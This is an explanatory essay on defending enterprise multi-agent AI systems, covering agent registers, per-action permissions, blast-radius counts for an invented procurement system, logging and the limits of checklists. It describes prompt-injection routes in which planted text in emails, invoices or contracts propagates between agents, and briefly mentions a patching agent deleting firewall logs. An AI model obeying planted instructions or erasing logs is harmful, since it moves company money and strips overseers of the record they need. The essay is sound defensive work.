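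The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want each company to keep a register of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any not on it. This would stop an attacker from using a forgotten server. It would also block a harmless tool that an employee hadn't registered, so the company needs a quick way to register new tools.

The access column lists each action separately, because "access to the finance system" could mean reading a budget or paying an invoice. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take. OpenAI wants security teams to verify who an agent is acting for, and the table could record this in another column.

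This access may grow after the assessment. When a task needs another permission, the Model Context Protocol has clients request it together with those they requested earlier, so that the agent does not lose any. An agent may therefore finish a long job with much more access than it had at the start. A company can limit this by ending the authorisation when the job is done, but the user then has to approve the permissions again next time.

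The fourth column needs to cover more than messages, because Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, including shared files. The payment agent never messages the reporting agent, but it leaves notes in a ledger that the reporting agent reads, so text from a supplier's invoice can pass from one to the other.

The currency tool could also leak data, which is easy to overlook. The procurement agent could put confidential figures into a call, and the outside firm would receive them. The NSA suggests a filter that lets data go only to specified addresses, but it would not stop this leak because the tool's address would be on the list. It would be better if the tool accepted only an amount and two currency codes. The amount could still carry a little information, but far less than free text.

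### Counting the blast radius

For a system of several agents, the blast radius of one agent is its own access plus the access of every agent it can cause to act, directly or through others. If *A(x)* is the set of actions that component *x* can take, and *R(a)* contains *a* and everything it can set to work, then:

B(a) = the union of A(x) for every x in R(a)

A union counts each action once, even if several agents can take it. The five agents in the invented system have 1, 3, 2, 2 and 2 actions, with no overlap. The mail agent can trigger the procurement agent, which can trigger the contract and payment agents, and the payment agent can influence the reporting agent. The mail agent's blast radius is therefore all 10 actions (1 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2), although it can only read a mailbox itself.

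The next table compares three versions of the system. In the first, all the agents share one credential that permits all ten actions. In the second, each agent has its own credential. The third adds checks that a planted instruction cannot get past to the procurement agent's requests for payments and contract changes. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Component the attacker compromises | One shared credential | Separate credentials | Separate credentials and checked requests |
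|---|---|---|---|
| Currency tool | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Mail agent | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Procurement agent | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Contract agent | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment agent | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Reporting agent | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Separate credentials greatly reduce the damage from a compromised contract or reporting agent. They make no difference for the mail agent, which reads the most text from strangers, because it can still influence every other agent. They barely help with the currency tool, through which the attacker gets in in this case. To limit the damage from these two, the company has to restrict what one agent can make another do.

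The payment check could be an ordinary program that compares each request with the company's list of suppliers' accounts and with a delivery record entered by warehouse staff. The procurement agent must not be able to alter the list or the record. A person could approve contract changes. These checks would delay advance payments and purchases with no delivery to record, such as consulting work, because someone would have to confirm them by hand.

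Small changes can undo much of the improvement. If the contract agent replied in free text instead of "done" or "failed", a malicious clause in a contract could reach the procurement agent. With separate credentials but no checks, the contract agent's blast radius would rise from 2 to 9. If another department let the procurement agent instruct a new warehouse agent that can take three further actions, the procurement agent's blast radius would rise from 9 to 12, although nobody had changed its settings. The company in the agencies' scenario would have missed both changes because it assessed permissions only once.

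Applying the Rule of Two to one agent at a time could also miss the danger. The payment agent has sensitive access and can make changes, but a reviewer might trust its input because it comes from another company agent, and so pass it. Under the NSA's principle, the procurement agent's request is untrusted input, so the payment agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

The count is an upper limit, since an agent may respond to only some of the requests it receives. The count also gives equal weight to reading a budget and making a payment. The company therefore has to consider the last column of the assessment alongside the count, and deal first with routes from outsiders' text to actions that are hard to undo. People can also extend the damage, for example if a manager cancels a good contract because of a false report.

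### Logs that connect an action to its cause

In the scenario, the log correctly records that a trusted agent approved the payment, but this is of little use to an investigator. If the agents share one credential, the log might not even show which agent acted. Separate credentials would identify the payment agent, but the investigator would still have to trace the request back through the procurement agent to the currency tool.

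The NSA recommends logging every use of a tool or model, with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. The Model Context Protocol's new convention for tracing requests could help connect these log entries, because a request can keep the same identifier as it passes between systems. The trace would not necessarily show which sentence in the context window caused the request.

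Complete logs create risks too. OWASP warns that attackers may find access tokens in protocol logs, and exact parameters can include customers' names or confidential prices. A company can log a hash of a document instead of its text. An investigator can then use the hash to confirm that a surviving document is the one the agent read, but cannot recover a lost document from it. A company might keep the full text for a short time in a store that few people can open, and keep the hashes for longer.

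The volume of logs is another difficulty. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents' long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce big, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything useful from. They want agents to have no write access to the logs, and a person to review any request to delete them. These controls would have stopped the patching agent from deleting the firewall logs, but they do not ensure that anybody reads the logs.

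### Little evidence that checklists prevent incidents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues support their list with real incidents and the advice of many experts. They also report that Amazon and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier work on agent threats or build it into products. This evidence shows that the risks are real and that companies use the material. To show that the material prevents incidents, researchers would have to compare similar organisations that did and did not use it.

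That comparison would be difficult. Companies that adopt a checklist probably take more care in other ways, so they might have fewer incidents anyway. They may also keep better logs and therefore discover more of their incidents. Tests of agents have a related problem. The agencies admit that the tests' present limitations make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent system's security reliably.

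Risk assessments usually combine the harm from an event with its likelihood. An assessor can list an agent's permissions, but the likelihood of a successful attack is much harder to determine. Suppose the company guesses that five emails with planted instructions reach the procurement system each year. Published attack success rates for one recent model range from about 0.1% to 57%, so the company would expect between one success in 200 years and almost three a year.

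A precise-looking score can hide this uncertainty. A company could instead assume that one of its agents will follow a planted instruction and ask whether the company could survive the result. This approach puts more weight on the blast radius (how much damage a compromised agent could do), which the company can measure and reduce. It can also lead to expensive protection against attacks that never happen, so a company with little to lose may reasonably accept more risk.

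### Advice to keep to low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering simpler solutions first, including removing tasks that are not worth doing. Yet they say in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and the NSA reports that companies use MCP in production in finance and law. Much of the official advice, such as human approval for high-stakes actions, makes sense only if organisations use agents for more than low-risk tasks.

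The advice is cautious for good reason, but taken literally it would rule out the procurement agent in the scenario. An agent could still compare offers and draft an order for an employee to approve, but the company would lose the time that automatic approval was meant to save.

Low-risk tasks are also hard to identify. A company that approved agents based on their tasks would probably approve the mail agent with little scrutiny, although that agent's blast radius includes payments.

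Some companies seem to be cautious in practice. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about how they used agents in mid-2026. The two main patterns were internal agents whose work a person or program could check, and narrowly limited agents that dealt with customers. Few organisations deliberately connected agents across departments. However, coding agents already delegated work to other agents, and employees' agents could interact through shared documents and calendars.

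Reid and colleagues thank ten people for these consultations, which were not a representative survey, and give no figures for how many companies follow each pattern. The accounts suggest that large networks of business agents were still uncommon among the organisations consulted, but they do not show how many companies separate credentials, keep inventories or read their logs. An organisation might also say it has no multi-agent system even though its employees' agents read and edit the same calendar.
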